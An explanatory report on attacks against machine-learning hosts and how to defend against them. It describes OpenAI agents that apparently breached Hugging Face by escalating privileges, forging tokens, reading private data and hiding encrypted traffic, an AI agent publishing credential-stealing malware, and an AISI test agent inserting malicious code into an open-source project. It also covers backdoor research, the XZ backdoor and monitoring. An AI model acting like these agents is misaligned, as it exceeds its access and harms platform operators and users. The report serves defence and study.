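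The worker also needs instructions for reading each dataset. Contributors can supply a configuration file that lists, for example, which files contain training examples and which contain test examples. A program called a loader follows this file, so the contributor controls some of the loader's instructions as well as its data.

HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, lets a file contain only a description of the data and the path to another file that holds the numbers. A laboratory therefore doesn't have to copy a huge recording that an instrument has already written to disk. On a host's server, though, the path could lead to any file the worker's account can read, and the loader would return that file's contents as if they were measurements.

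Configuration files can contain templates, which are text with blanks for the loader to fill in. A contributor with 1,000 files whose addresses differ only in a number can write the address once. But some template languages also evaluate expressions, which can call Python functions and so run any code unless the host restricts them. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is riskier still because a pickle file can call functions as part of normal loading.

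A configuration file can also name a program for the loader to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the software company JFrog found in November. An AI agent published a fake language model whose configuration file pointed to Python code that stole passwords and keys. The code ran on the computer of anyone who loaded the model with a setting that permits outside code. The agent published its own keys by testing the model on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

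### From one dataset to several clusters

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the intruder took between 9 and 13 July, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the early actions were on other companies' systems. The intruder was inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days.

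On Saturday 11 July, the intruder uploaded a dataset that used HDF5's ability to reference other files. A worker opened it and returned some of its own local files, including its source code and its startup settings, which contained secrets. The worker had not yet run any of the intruder's code. Hugging Face's first announcement described both flaws as ways to run code, but its timeline corrected this.

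A second flaw, in how the same loader handled templates, did let the intruder run code. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 41 workers on which its models eventually ran code. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the intruder then gained full control of servers that ran the workers (19:53 UTC), read a store of 136 production keys half an hour later, and reached a shared credential with administrator rights at 22:43.

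Hugging Face found that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain the test's challenges and solutions. The intruder also read an internal database, including records of users' searches. OpenAI's report says that its models downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request that ran on Hugging Face's build servers, but nobody merged it. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public traces, reports that the agents also searched Hugging Face's Slack messages.

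Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users run on the site), and the software it publishes was clean. This is partly due to the intruder's goal. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's authors, as saying that the agent issued every destructive cloud command as a simulation. An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor in popular models might have used the same access very differently.

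### Why an allowlist of addresses did not help

Hugging Face's defence against hostile configuration files stopped the intruder's first attempts. According to Elastic, a company that sells security software, the intruder initially tried to make the loader contact the cloud provider's internal address for information about the server. This failed because the loader accepted only approved remote addresses. The intruder then gave it paths to files on the worker's own disk. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out that the check applied only to remote addresses, so it did not block local paths.

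Cutting off the worker's internet access would not have prevented this leak either, because the worker returned the secrets through the ordinary preview. A worker has to be able to return rows to the person who asked for them, and in this case the rows it returned were its own settings.

Once the intruder could run code, it no longer had to use the loader or obey its list. It left commands for the workers in a public dataset on Hugging Face, and the workers uploaded their results to the same place. Workers have to read datasets from Hugging Face, so blocking every other website would still have let the commands through. The host could have prevented the uploads by giving workers read-only access, but only if the network had also rejected credentials that the intruder brought from elsewhere.

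### How one worker led to the whole platform

The two flaws gave the intruder control of workers that previewed datasets. The intruder's next steps depended on what those workers, and the servers they ran on, had permission to access.

| What the intruder could reach | What it gained | A narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent database password in the worker's settings | An internal database | A short-lived password for the few records the worker needs |
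| The cloud's internal information address | The server's own cloud credentials | No access to that address from workers |
| One store with 136 production keys | Access to many unrelated services | A separate store for each service |
| A reusable key to the company's private network | 181 enrolments of machines under its control | A key that works once, for one known machine |
| The key that signs identity tokens | The ability to make valid tokens for itself | A signing service whose key no worker can read |
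| A connector shared between clusters | Administrator rights | A different credential for each cluster |

The connector did the most damage. According to noze, a configuration error had put the connector's account in a group with unlimited rights. Such an error can go unnoticed for years because everything works and legitimate programs have no reason to test whether they have extra rights.

Narrow permissions stopped the intruder in another part of the attack. OpenAI reports that one of its agents used the template flaw on a different worker and obtained that server's temporary credentials. The agent could use them to read information about the server and its own container, but the cluster refused its attempts to list other resources or read their secrets. The same flaw could expose one server or the whole platform, depending on which credentials the intruder found.

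Tailscale, whose software runs the private network that the intruder joined, found no flaw in its product but accepted some responsibility. It argues that permanent keys remain normal because replacing them takes work. One alternative is a store that hands out short-lived credentials, and another is a proxy that adds the credential to each request, so that the worker never has it. Tailscale sells such a proxy, so it has an interest in recommending one. The proxy does stop an intruder from copying the key, because the key isn't on the machine, but an intruder that controls the worker can still send requests through the proxy.

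### Why nobody stopped it sooner

The intruder gained full control of a server on Saturday evening, and its last recorded action came about 42 hours later, on Monday, after Hugging Face had cut its network access. Several of the company's security tools produced warnings during that time. Hugging Face credits AI-assisted analysis with linking the signals that revealed the intrusion, but noze reports that the warnings were never connected during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the company's system failed to alert the team on call.

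Most of the warnings would have looked minor by themselves. On 11 July alone, the intruder carried out 7,677 of the reconstructed actions, or about one every 11 seconds. Hugging Face found that most actions in the campaign achieved nothing. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path.

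A simple calculation shows why connecting weak signals matters. Suppose a host has 1,000 workers, and each of three kinds of warning appears on a harmless worker on 1% of days. Each kind then produces ten false alarms a day, and staff soon learn to ignore them. If the three are independent, they will all appear on the same harmless worker on the same day with probability

$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6},$$

which is about one false alarm in 1,000 days for all the workers together. A host could afford to wake someone up for that. The warnings are not fully independent in practice, since a software update can trigger all three at once, so the real rate would be higher.

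The intruder's messages were also hard to recognise because the intruder had compressed and encrypted them and sent them through ordinary public websites, which security tools tend to classify as harmless. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face later recovered by decrypting the traffic.

In an introduction on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, recommends planting decoys, such as a password that opens nothing and that no legitimate program uses. Anyone who tries it has almost certainly been searching where they shouldn't, so a single attempt justifies an urgent alert. Decoys suit this kind of intruder well, because an agent that collects and tests every key it finds is likely to try one.

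### When the AI models refused to help

Hugging Face needed to know which secrets the intruder had taken. Reading 17,600 actions by hand would have been too slow, so it first gave the logs to leading AI models that other companies host. The models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work.

These refusals have a sensible purpose. To help with the investigation, a model has to decode hostile commands, explain which flaws they exploit and work out what they would do. An attacker could use the same explanation to repair a failed attack or aim it at someone else. The provider sees only the text of the request, and an attacker can claim to be investigating an incident as easily as a real investigator can. Hugging Face acknowledged this and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

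Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the logs, and the working credentials referenced in them, inside the company. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone’s permission." Attackers can also download the model without asking permission.

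A provider could reduce the problem by checking the identity of security teams in advance and placing fewer restrictions on them. This would help a large company with a permanent security team more than a volunteer project that has no such team when it discovers an intrusion. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises organisations to test their tools on real malicious material before they need them, and to keep a model they can run themselves. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but a small project could arrange in advance to borrow it from a university or another project.

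The model that analyses the logs also needs to be isolated. An attack log is full of text the attacker wrote, so it could contain instructions aimed at the model, like the hostile issues that Codex's labelling agent read. If the model can only read a copy of the logs and write a report, the worst outcome is a wrong report.

### What Hugging Face repaired

Hugging Face closed both loader flaws, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also asked users to replace their own access tokens, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week. The news site Forkast reports that the company also blocked workers from the cloud's internal information address and gave the shared connector separate credentials for each cluster. These last two changes would limit what an attacker could do with another loader flaw.

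The company also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The intruder had left code from security exercises on many machines, and according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, staff struggled to tell it from genuine rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. They rebuilt any system they had doubts about. Rebuilding is much more work than deleting suspicious files, but it doesn't rely on finding all of them.

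### Safer ways to accept data

A host could ban loading programs written by contributors. This would remove the most direct way to run code, but it would not have stopped this intrusion, because the dataset exploited Hugging Face's own loader. To prevent such an attack, the host would also have to ban templates and references to other files. Contributors with unusual datasets, such as recordings whose transcripts are in a separate archive, would then have to rearrange their data before uploading, and might have to store a second copy.

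Accepting only a few simple formats goes further. Plain tables of text and numbers leave much less room for hidden instructions than HDF5 does. Parquet, a common format for large tables, is also a reasonable choice, but its specification includes a field for pointing to data in another file, so the host should choose a reader that rejects that field. The restriction can be a loss for scientists because some data doesn't fit naturally into a table, for example a climate model's output, which has several dimensions and attached units.

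The host can reduce this problem by storing every format but previewing only the simple ones. A climate scientist could still share an HDF5 file, but visitors would have to download it to see its contents, and they would take on the risk of opening it. A reference to a local file does little harm on a visitor's laptop if the data it reads stays there, but a pickle file can run code on every computer that loads it.

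Simple formats also don't protect against bugs in the software that reads them. OpenAI reports that one of its agents used another HDF5 technique to make a worker return part of its own memory. Turning off references to other files might not have prevented this. The host therefore also needs a design that stays safe when that software has an unknown flaw.

The host can split the worker into two programs. The first has permission to fetch the dataset and copies the files into a new sandbox, but never interprets their contents. The second runs inside the sandbox without secrets or a network connection, reads the files and returns a limited number of rows. A hostile dataset could still make the second program reveal the files in its sandbox, but these are only the dataset and publicly available software. The first program must treat the returned rows as untrusted text. The host must also use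 a new sandbox for each dataset, or one contributor could read another's private data.

This design would probably have stopped the intrusion at its first step, with little inconvenience to users. They would wait slightly longer for a preview, and datasets that fetch some of their content from other websites would lose their previews unless the first program downloaded that content in advance. Most of the work falls on the host, which has to build and maintain the system. If a sandbox takes half a second to start, previewing a million datasets adds about 139 hours of machine time, which a large hub can spread over many servers.

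Short-lived, narrow credentials limit the damage if the sandbox fails. A worker could receive a token that reads one dataset and expires after ten minutes. An intruder who controls the worker could use that token and any that arrive later, but none of them would open the production database. Short lifetimes don't help if the intruder can make new tokens. In July the intruder at Hugging Face stole a signing key, and OpenAI reports that one of its agents used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account.

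Users notice short lifetimes most when the host also applies them to personal access tokens. A token that expires after an hour will interrupt an overnight upload unless the upload program can renew it, and a researcher's old script may stop working. But OpenAI's models had also found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, and those accounts could write to the platform. The intruder could not have used those credentials if they had already expired.

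## Harmful code that passes review and tests

Sandboxes and short-lived credentials give little protection once a host has adopted a submission, because the code then runs with the project's own access and on its users' computers. In February 2024, a patient contributor who had become one of the two maintainers of XZ Utils, a free compression library that many Linux systems include, published a release containing a backdoor.

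### How a stranger became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ as an unpaid hobby for more than a decade. On 29 October 2021, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch. More followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect. In the spring of 2022, two other accounts began complaining on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over. Collin answered that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". The complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so someone probably made up both people to pressure Collin.

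By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change XZ's code directly, and in March 2023 they published a release for the first time. They also arranged to receive reports of bugs that Google's automatic fuzzing service found in XZ. Jia Tan added the malicious code on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after their first patch.

The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server. The usual SSH software doesn't use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify it in a way that loads XZ's library into the login program. Once loaded, the backdoor let its author run any command on the server by sending a hidden message, without logging in.

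### Why review missed it, and a delay did not

The xz backdoor left compression working, so ordinary tests would not catch it. Most of the malicious code was in compressed files that looked like test data. Compression libraries need odd and damaged files for testing, and nobody can review such files by reading them. Andres Freund, the developer who made the attack public in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), noticed that no test in the first malicious release used the planted files.

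The script that put the hidden code into the library was only in the release archive, the package of source files that distributions download. It was not in the public repository, where people look at changes, so a developer who compiled XZ straight from the repository would have got a clean library. Release archives normally contain some extra generated files, so one more didn't stand out. The script also inserted the code only when someone was building a Debian- or Fedora-style package.

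Freund found the backdoor by accident. On a development version of Debian, SSH logins were using a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, was reporting problems in XZ's library. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 because the backdoor did a slow search through the program's memory at startup. Freund traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

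Finding the backdoor took some luck. Jia Tan had already published a second version that dealt with the memory errors, and a faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer. A host can rely a little less on luck by recording how long its programs normally take and investigating any unexplained slowdown.

### What a good record shows

Suppose that an honest, competent contributor sends a good patch with probability $h$, and some other kind of contributor does so with probability $a$. After $n$ good patches in a row, the odds that the contributor is of the other kind are

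$$\frac{P(\text{other})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\left(\frac{a}{h}\right)^{n}.$$

If the concern is a careless programmer with $a=0.7$, and $h=0.95$, then 20 good patches divide the odds that the contributor is careless by about 450. A patient attacker deliberately sends good patches, so $a$ is about equal to $h$ and the odds that the contributor is an attacker barely change. Those odds may even rise over time if attackers are less likely than volunteers to lose interest and leave.

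A contributor's good record is strong evidence of skill but very weak evidence of intentions. Requiring one does keep out attackers who won't spend two years on useful work, but AI agents may greatly reduce the effort this takes. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting real-world harm.

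A host can reasonably check a skilled contributor's work less closely for mistakes, but changes to releases, test files and build scripts deserve the same scrutiny whoever sends them.

### Training code that plants a backdoor

Training code can also do harm through the model it produces. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) changed only the code that computes the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. They assumed an attacker who knows the task and the general kind of data, but never sees the actual data, the training run or the finished model. During training, the altered code creates its own examples containing a trigger and trains the model towards a second goal, responding to the trigger as the attacker wants. The code balances the two goals automatically, so the model learns both.

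| Task | Accuracy without → with the backdoor | Effect of the trigger | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 65.3% → 65.3% | The model calls any object a hen | 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | 95.8% → 96.0% | The model adds or multiplies the digits | 95% |
| Counting faces in a photo | 87.3% → 86.9% | The model identifies particular people | 62% |
| Judging film reviews | 91.4% → 91.3% | Any review that mentions a certain name counts as positive | 98% |

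In the second task, the backdoored model scored slightly higher than the clean one. The difference could easily be luck, but a host that keeps the highest-scoring model would have kept the backdoored one.

The attack depends on nobody reading the loss code closely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that inspection can find it, but the tests in three popular machine-learning repositories checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contains), not its value. Training for the second goal also takes extra time and memory. Most users wouldn't notice, because they don't know how long training should take. A host that reruns every submission on the same hardware does know, and a slower script completes fewer training steps within autoresearch's five-minute limit.

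*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) cites work from the same year in which the backdoor enters through the machine-learning framework or the programming environment, so a backdoor can be present even when the training script is clean.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that a model learns only from the labels of its training examples. An attacker might want a trigger rule that defenders can't work out even after seeing some triggers. Kaneko proved that this is impossible for such backdoors. If a model can learn the rule through training, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by repeating that training. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible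 to reconstruct.

The defender needs examples of the trigger, though, and a host that doesn't suspect an attack has none. The host should at least keep every script it has adopted. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the loss code contains the method for making triggers, so an investigator can use it to generate as many as needed.

### A backdoor in the network's design

Retraining a model from scratch removes a backdoor stored in its weights (its learned numbers), but a backdoor built into its architecture (the calculations it performs and their order) can survive. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with an image classifier that has an extra connection from the input to a late layer. The connection adds almost nothing for ordinary images, but it overwhelms the later layers when a small checkerboard appears in the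 corner. It has no weights of its own, so training can't simply switch it off.

On a standard set of small images in ten classes, the backdoored network was 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.4% for a clean one. Adding the checkerboard trigger reduced its accuracy to 10.0%, no better than guessing. The researchers then discarded the weights and trained the same architecture on photographs of celebrities. Two backdoors that relied on the weights disappeared, but the architectural one survived. In the examples shown, the trigger made the network label every face as Will Smith.

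In this version of the attack, the attacker could make the network fail but couldn't choose in advance which wrong answer it would give. The backdoor also needed a direct path from input to output that training could not alter, so Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with such a path. Legitimate designs also connect distant layers directly, so someone has to judge which connections are justified.

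Later attacks are less limited. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that cleaning the data, resetting the weights or fine-tuning won't by itself remove a backdoor built into a model's architecture. Küchler and colleagues built such backdoors into language models. Servers usually process several users' requests in one batch, and a few added operations let an attacker copy or replace another user's answer.

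They also wrote a checker that analyses a model's calculations to prove that no information passes between requests in a batch. They ran it on public models and found more than 200 that leak information by accident. Such a proof is much stronger than a reviewer's opinion, but it rules out only this one harm.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* that an attacker can also control a backdoor's effect. In their models, which handle both images and text, a trigger word pushes the internal calculation in a direction the attacker has chosen, for instance towards a brand. They cite earlier studies that found architectural backdoors hard to detect in simpler networks, and expect detection to be harder still in large models with several connected modules. They therefore propose auditing the code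 that comes with a model as well as its learned weights.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company could build in a secret rule, so that a small change to the last digits of the requested amount always leads to approval, and then sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether the bank could find out. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $D$ that runs in a feasible time, the difference

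$$\bigl|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|$$

is negligible, which means that the test might as well guess.

They proved that if the bank can only feed inputs to the model and see its outputs (black-box access), the company can backdoor any model by adding a check for a digital signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. If the bank can also see every weight and all the training data (white-box access), their proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. In that case, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

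Both results assume, like much of modern cryptography, that no feasible program can solve certain mathematical problems. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns one of the white-box constructions into working code.

Two papers from 2026 bring the theory closer to networks that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoored ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. On one standard dataset, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and the backdoor lowered normal accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is chance. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean copy that has similar random noise in its weights, and it assumes that finding a faint, sparse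 pattern in such noise is infeasible.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger result for a narrower class of deep networks, whose first layer is random and never trained. Even a test with unlimited computing power can barely tell the backdoored networks from clean ones. The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a different input that the network treats as almost the same. The paper also shows that one of the 2022 backdoors, though hard to detect, gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently do better than the person who has it.

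These theorems are about finished models. A host that receives a training script is in a better position than the bank, because a signature check would be visible in the script. The host can also supply the random numbers itself, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, so that a contributor can't tamper with them. Choosing new seeds for every rerun, which already protects against lucky results, therefore also prevents this tampering, provided the script uses those seeds.

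A host that accepts finished weights has no such remedy, but it may still be able to neutralise a backdoor it cannot find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for some relationships between the inputs and the correct answers.

### A real improvement can carry a backdoor

Validation loss is an average, and a rare trigger hardly affects it. If the trigger changes the model's behaviour on a share $\rho$ of the validation text and raises the loss there by $\Delta$, the average rises by

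$$\rho\,\Delta.$$

If $\rho$ is one in a million and $\Delta$ is 10 bits per byte, the rise is 0.00001 bits per byte, or 1/200 of the 0.002 variation between random seeds in autoresearch@home. A trigger that only the contributor knows probably never occurs in the validation text, which would make $\rho$ zero.

So the edit that lowers the loss from 1.120 to 1.105 could contain both a better training method and a backdoor. The gain would hold up with new seeds, new text and a larger model.

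### Smaller changes and more reviewers

Autoresearch confines each edit to one file, which makes the edit easier to read and would have kept out the binary test files that hid the XZ backdoor. But that file contains the loss calculation and the architecture, and a few lines in either are enough to add a backdoor.

AI code reviewers detect more attacks when they examine fewer pull requests at once. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested three such reviewers, running on various models, against 208 working attacks built for ten open-source projects. The reviewers detected 50–60% of the attacks when they examined each pull request separately, but 16–22% when they examined 24 together. Splitting an attack across several pull requests changed the detection rate by at most five percentage points, so a host gains little from keeping pull requests small if it then reviews a month of them together.

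Adding reviewers helps if they are likely to notice different things. If each reviewer independently finds a backdoor with probability $p$, then $k$ reviewers find it with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ were 10%, a host would need 22 reviewers for a 90% chance of finding it. If nobody can recognise the harmful part by reading it, as with XZ's binary test files, $p$ is close to zero and more reviewers hardly help.

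A second reviewer with a specific job probably helps more than another general reader. One person could compare every release archive with the repository, and another could ask what each operation in a new architecture is for. The host also needs to know that its reviewers are different people, since whoever was behind Jia Tan seems to have used several names.

### Building from the source that people reviewed

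A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions on the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Outsiders can then check that a published program comes from the public source. Within days of the XZ backdoor's discovery, some distributions took a related precaution. Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the repository on 28 March 2024, and the Haiku operating system moved to repository snapshots two days later.

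If they had done so earlier, the script in the release archive would never have run. The attacker could have put the script in the repository instead, but other people could have seen it there. A reproducible build doesn't make the source any safer, because harmful source code reproduces as exactly as good code.

Signatures would have helped even less, because Jia Tan was allowed to publish releases. They help against an outsider who swaps a file, but only if someone checks them. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked AI assistants to install research software 1,920 times, usually supplying a signature or some other statement of origin. The assistants opened such a statement in nine trials and never verified one.

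The host can apply the same principle to a trained model by training the final version itself, from code it has reviewed, and never using the contributor's weights. Bit-for-bit comparison is harder with trained models because GPU results can vary between machines.

### Taking the idea and leaving the code

Many improvements to training code can be described in a sentence or two, such as "use a smaller batch and take more steps". The host can have a trusted person implement the change from that description without copying the contributor's code. This leaves out anything the description doesn't mention, including a second goal in the loss calculation. It also tests the explanation, because if the gain disappears in the rewritten version, it came from something else in the original code, possibly a bug, a trick or a useful detail the contributor forgot to mention.

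Rewriting a submission from a description fails when the harmful part belongs to the idea itself. A contributor could describe an unusual connection in the network as essential, and a faithful rewrite would include it. Rewriting a large change also takes hours of skilled work, so the method suits the few short edits that a project means to keep for a long time. An AI model could reduce this work, but it should see only a description that a person has checked. If it saw the submission, it might copy the harmful part or follow hidden instructions.

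### What AI reviewers catch

AI review costs little enough to use on every submission. A reviewer that detects half of attacks, as in PRWeaver's better case, is useful against someone who tries often, because five independent attempts would all get through only about 3% of the time. It offers much less reassurance against a single careful attack like the one on XZ.

AI review can also show people where to look. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents LILY, a tool that checks individual changes and whole releases for backdoors. Its test set included 13 harmful and 432 safe commits, and 50 harmful and 50 safe releases. In the release tests, the code differed by 1,589 to 2.1 million lines, depending on the program. LILY's reports averaged between one and twelve lines, short enough for a person to read carefully even for a project the size of PHP, and every report pointed to code that revealed the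 backdoor.

A newer approach is to examine how training changed the model's weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI reviewer received a one-page summary of the changes made by fine-tuning. In a small experiment at each of two model sizes, it correctly described all nine backdoors and raised no false alarm on 27 clean updates. With only 27 clean cases, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%.

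A larger test produced 12 false alarms and seven misses. Five of the misses were updates in which only 4% of the training examples carried the backdoor, which left little evidence to find. The models in the small experiment had at most a billion parameters, so the method may work differently on large ones. But a typical review took 12 seconds, so a host could run one on every model it trains from outside code, even when the code looks clean.

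## Open training runs: checking work done on other people's machines

Some hosts don't have enough computers to train the final model themselves, so they borrow machines from strangers over the internet. The host writes the code, and the contributors run it and send back results. But contributors can change anything on their own machines, including the host's software, so the host has to judge the work by the results.

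### Giving the same job to two machines

SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Like other volunteer computing projects, it gave the same piece of work to more than one computer and compared the results.

Suppose a share $f$ of the machines collude, so that any two of them return the same false result for the same job. If the host sends each job to two machines picked at random and accepts a result that both return, it accepts a false result with probability about $f^2$. With $f$ at 10%, that is about 1% of jobs. This check doubles the computation for every job.

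The two machines will disagree on another 18% of jobs. If the host asks a third machine to decide, the colluders win 2.8% of jobs in all, by the earlier formula for a vote of two out of three. It is better to discard both results and start again with two new machines until a pair agrees. A false result then passes with probability

$$\frac{f^2}{f^2+(1-f)^2},$$

or about 1.2%, and each job takes 2.4 runs on average instead of 2.2.

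These figures depend on $f$ staying small, which the host can't guarantee if one party can register a thousand machines. Errors can also coincide without collusion, for instance if the machines' owners all use the same shortcut to save time.

With language models, two honest machines often produce different results as well. Computers round after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums into parts, and different GPUs split them differently. When a model writes text, a tiny difference can change which word it picks, and the two texts may then have little in common. To reduce such mismatches, BOINC, the volunteer-computing software that grew out of SETI@home, can send both copies of a job to computers of the same type. But this leaves fewer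 machines to choose from, so one party can more easily get both copies.

### One answer's path through INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the host checked each result against its own copy of the model instead of against a second contributor's result. Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program rewards correct answers, and training makes similar answers more likely. The run started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters (weights), and used 259,000 mathematics and 26,000 programming problems.

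Outside machines, called workers, generated the answers, and Prime Intellect's own cluster did the training. Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so strangers could do most of the computation without changing the model directly.

A worker has to download the current model before it can answer anything. The model is a 62 GB file, which took 14 minutes on average to reach all the workers. The worker then compares the file's checksum with the one the training cluster published. This check protects the worker, because Prime Intellect penalises answers from the wrong model even if a damaged download was the cause.

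The worker doesn't choose its problems. Its software selects them with a random-number generator that starts from

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address}\times\text{step} + \text{submissions so far in this step}.$$

The host can repeat the selection exactly. The count rises only when the worker submits something, so a worker who discards a hard problem gets the same one again. However, a worker can calculate in advance which problems an address will receive, so someone who can create addresses freely could keep trying new ones until they found one with easy problems. The host could prevent this by including in the formula a random number that it publishes at the start of each step.

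As the model writes its answer, the worker records a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slows generation by about 1%. The worker then scores the answer by comparing it with the known solution if it is mathematical, or by running tests in a sandbox if it is a program. A correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, with no partial credit, because a model could get partial credit by memorising the public tests. The score also falls by 0.0003 for every token above or below the length requested in the problem, so a correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long scores 0.7.

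When the worker uploads its file, validators run by Prime Intellect apply these checks:

| What the validator checks | What the check is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| The file has the expected format | Files that crash the training program |
| The problem is the one the seed selects | Picking easy problems |
| The fingerprint matches the host's own calculation | Using a smaller or altered model |
| The answer reaches the maximum length, or stops where the model gave stopping a probability above 10% | Cutting answers short to save computation |
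| The model gave the chosen tokens plausible probabilities | Letting a cheaper model write the text |
| Rewards and other reported numbers lie within fixed limits | Absurd values |

If a file fails, the worker loses its deposit and its place in the run. If the file passes, the cluster recalculates the probability of every token with its own copy of the model, because the workers' figures were numerically unstable. Each training step uses 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 problems. The cluster skips any problem whose answers all earned the same reward, because the model learns nothing from them.

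Validators checked a random sample of the submitted data, usually within a minute. In the run with shorter answers, the cluster had enough checked answers for a training step about 22 minutes after the workers received the model. The finished model scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B on mathematics and programming tests (for example, 78.8 against 76.6 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition) and slightly lower on a test of following instructions.

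The failures Jaghouar and colleagues describe came from the training method and the software. In preliminary tests, training collapsed late in the run whenever they used PyTorch's compiler. They suspect a single faulty kernel generated by the compiler, so they turned the compiler off for the main run. A host therefore also has to watch for faults in software it trusts.

### How TOPLOC recognises the right model

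*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds its fingerprint from the numbers a model's last layer produces before the model chooses a token. There are 4,096 of these in one of the models tested. Rounding changes the small numbers most, and the large ones come out nearly the same on any GPU, so TOPLOC records only the 128 largest numbers and their positions, once every 32 tokens.

TOPLOC finds the one polynomial of degree at most 127 that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients at two bytes each. Storing each position and value separately would take six bytes per pair. TOPLOC uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders, so the polynomial itself adds no rounding errors. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full lists for 32 tokens.

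To check an answer, the host runs the model on the finished text, finds the 128 largest numbers, puts their positions into the worker's polynomial and compares the results with its own numbers. A computer stores a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The host accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas of the remaining values are close on average.

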